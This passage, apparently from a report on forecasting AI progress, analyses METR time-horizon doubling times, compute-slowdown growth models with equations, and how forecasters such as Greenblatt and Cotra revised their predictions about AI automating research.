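In January, METR also calculated the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, using old estimates for models it had not retested, and got 196 days, almost the same as before. The shorter figure of 4.3 months comes from starting in 2023, when growth was faster, and from changing the tasks.

METR's old and new estimates show how much each choice mattered.

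| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. For example, the horizon of the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, although neither model had changed. Over the 877 days between the two models, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old tasks, or once every 188 days, and 5.9 times on the new tasks, or once every 148 days.

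METR attributes this to a slightly different distribution of task difficulty. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks, so a new set could easily favour newer models more than the old one did. The 95% intervals for the doubling times since 2023 overlap widely, at 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 for the new ones. The new set has more long tasks, which makes it better suited to measuring recent models, but METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more.

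Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again in their November revision. Its figure of 3.6 months can't be read as a further speed-up since January, because part of the difference may come from the change in tasks.

Small changes in the doubling time have large effects on long forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one month of working time would take about eight more doublings, which is 4.8 years at the paper's long-run rate of one every 218 days, or 2.4 years at one every 3.6 months.

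None of these rates applies to work where success depends on judgment. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for such work because software can't readily check the answer, or because it may take months to see whether a choice, such as a new research direction, was right. Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the study of GPT-4's prime numbers, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

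AI performance on ordinary work inside AI companies also seems to lag behind the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If that gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast without changing its rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for measuring a rate, as the ECI's record shows, so the evidence for the gap's size is stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

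### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Some forecasters have tried to anticipate a change of pace instead of extending the trend. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw a reasonably strong case for very fast progress that year, because developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and had larger training runs under way. Greenblatt (2025) later explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* that this might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August.

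GPT-5 reached a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. That is 1.8 doublings from o1's 39 minutes, half the 3.6 needed to reach eight hours. METR's revision of GPT-5's figure to 214 minutes reduces the shortfall but doesn't remove it. Greenblatt had considered the jump to eight hours plausible, though he hadn't predicted it. He treated its absence as evidence and lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

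He then forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. Starting from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, that rate gives 5.6 hours in late November 2025, slightly above the 5.3 hours that Claude Opus 4.5 reached in the same revision. It gives 7.5 hours in early February 2026, well below the roughly 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new forecast may still have been right, but it already looked slow after six months.

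Ajeya Cotra made a clearer mistake in the same direction. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure in case the faster recent pace continued.

Within a month of Cotra's forecast, Opus 4.6 had covered more than half of the required doublings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure by December would be over 100 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives 96 hours by the end of the year, which is close to her new guess and four times her old one.

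She also based her revision on evidence other than the uncertain 12-hour estimate. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from detailed specifications, work that would have taken a person weeks or months.

Cotra also gives a reason why horizons might start growing faster than any steady doubling. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project has parts that several people could do at once, and a project lasting years almost has to be divided. If most long projects consist of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might handle projects of nearly any length by giving the parts to copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project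 cleanly enough might itself take two months.

In that case, the time one person needs would no longer be a good measure of difficulty. A colleague of hers suggested using the calendar time a large team would need instead. For METR's shorter tasks the two times are almost the same, so we can't tell from past data what happens when they differ.

Greenblatt's eight-hour case was too fast, and the next two forecasts were too slow. The slow forecasts both gave considerable weight to growth before the latest speed-up, which is normally sensible. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

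### If progress depends on computing power

Whether growth slows depends on what has been driving it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that growth follows the supply of computation.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods $A$. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which use compute $E$:

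$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experiments grow at a steady rate, efficiency settles into a steady rate too, and this ratio stays constant. That requires

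$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g$ means growth rate. If training and experiments both grow at the rate $g$, the time horizon grows at

$$g_{\text{horizon}}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Everything multiplying $g$ is constant, so halving the growth of computation would halve the growth of the horizon.

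The least certain assumption is that $\gamma$ stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained by the same methods. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose in nearly a straight line with training compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each developer had balanced model size and training data.

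The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the check decisive.

OpenAI projects that the growth of computation will slow after about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

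A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of their doublings come after it. Suppose horizons double every 7 months for the first four doublings and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away then takes 56 months instead of 42, a delay of 14 months. A milestone ten doublings away takes 112 months instead of 70, a delay of 42 months.

Progress in 2026 was faster than the seven-month doubling time that the model started from. The model can explain this if compute also grew faster, but METR was confident that training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. The model could still hold if compute for experiments grew faster or if new methods produced a one-off gain. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, so outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

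### If faster research compounds

Cotra, by contrast, thinks a reasonable default expectation is that if AI already speeds up researchers, they will build better AI sooner, and that AI will speed them up further. She says a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

The two arguments differ mainly over what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only effective input, so extra human or AI labour makes no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption can be disputed and that it rules out runaway progress from better software alone. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally.

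Both assumptions fit into an extended model in the appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper, which adds labour $L$. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

$$\frac{E^{(1-\alpha)\lambda}\,L^{\alpha\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

When $\alpha=0$, labour has no effect and the model reduces to the original. Cotra's assumption corresponds to $\alpha=\tfrac{1}{2}$. If companies hire people at the same rate as they add computation, the horizon still grows in proportion to computation. With automation, this no longer holds, because the amount of labour then depends on how good the AI is.

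Suppose that each doubling of efficiency multiplies the researchers' effective labour by $2^{\varphi}$. With computation held fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

$$A^{\alpha\lambda\varphi-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up if $\alpha\lambda\varphi$ is greater than $\beta$, which means that the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress slows down if $\alpha\lambda\varphi$ is smaller than $\beta$.

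We can make a rough guess at the threshold from Whitfill and colleagues' figures. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, and that OpenAI's computation has grown around 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as its time horizons. Efficiency and computation therefore grow at almost the same rate, so $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are almost equal. If labour and computation are equally important, $\varphi$ would then have to be above 2, which means that each doubling of efficiency would have to make researchers more than four times as productive.

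That threshold is high, but it comes from an estimate that left out labour. If labour has been growing more slowly than computation, the threshold is somewhat lower. Computation is also still growing, so AI could increase the pace for several years even if it doesn't reach the threshold for doing so without that growth.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled persuaded some forecasters that compounding had begun. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that by November, all of the group's forecasters expected this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. AI was speeding up research more than they had expected, and they put this effect five months ahead of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

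The public frontier has not shown a comparable speed-up. In spring 2026, Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two major models would score above the ECI trend. Fable 5 and Astra were both less than a point above the line fitted to models up to GPT-5, so by that test the industry's pace had not changed. This is consistent with METR, because Anthropic started behind OpenAI and could improve faster than the frontier while catching up.

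The next few releases may not show whether the pace has changed either. Epoch AI's trend puts the best score at 170 on 1 January 2027, with a prediction interval from 166 to 176. If the industry's pace had doubled to 28 points a year when Astra came out, the best score would be about 175 by then and would stay inside the interval until about February. If the pace had returned to 6 points a year, the score would stay inside until about April.
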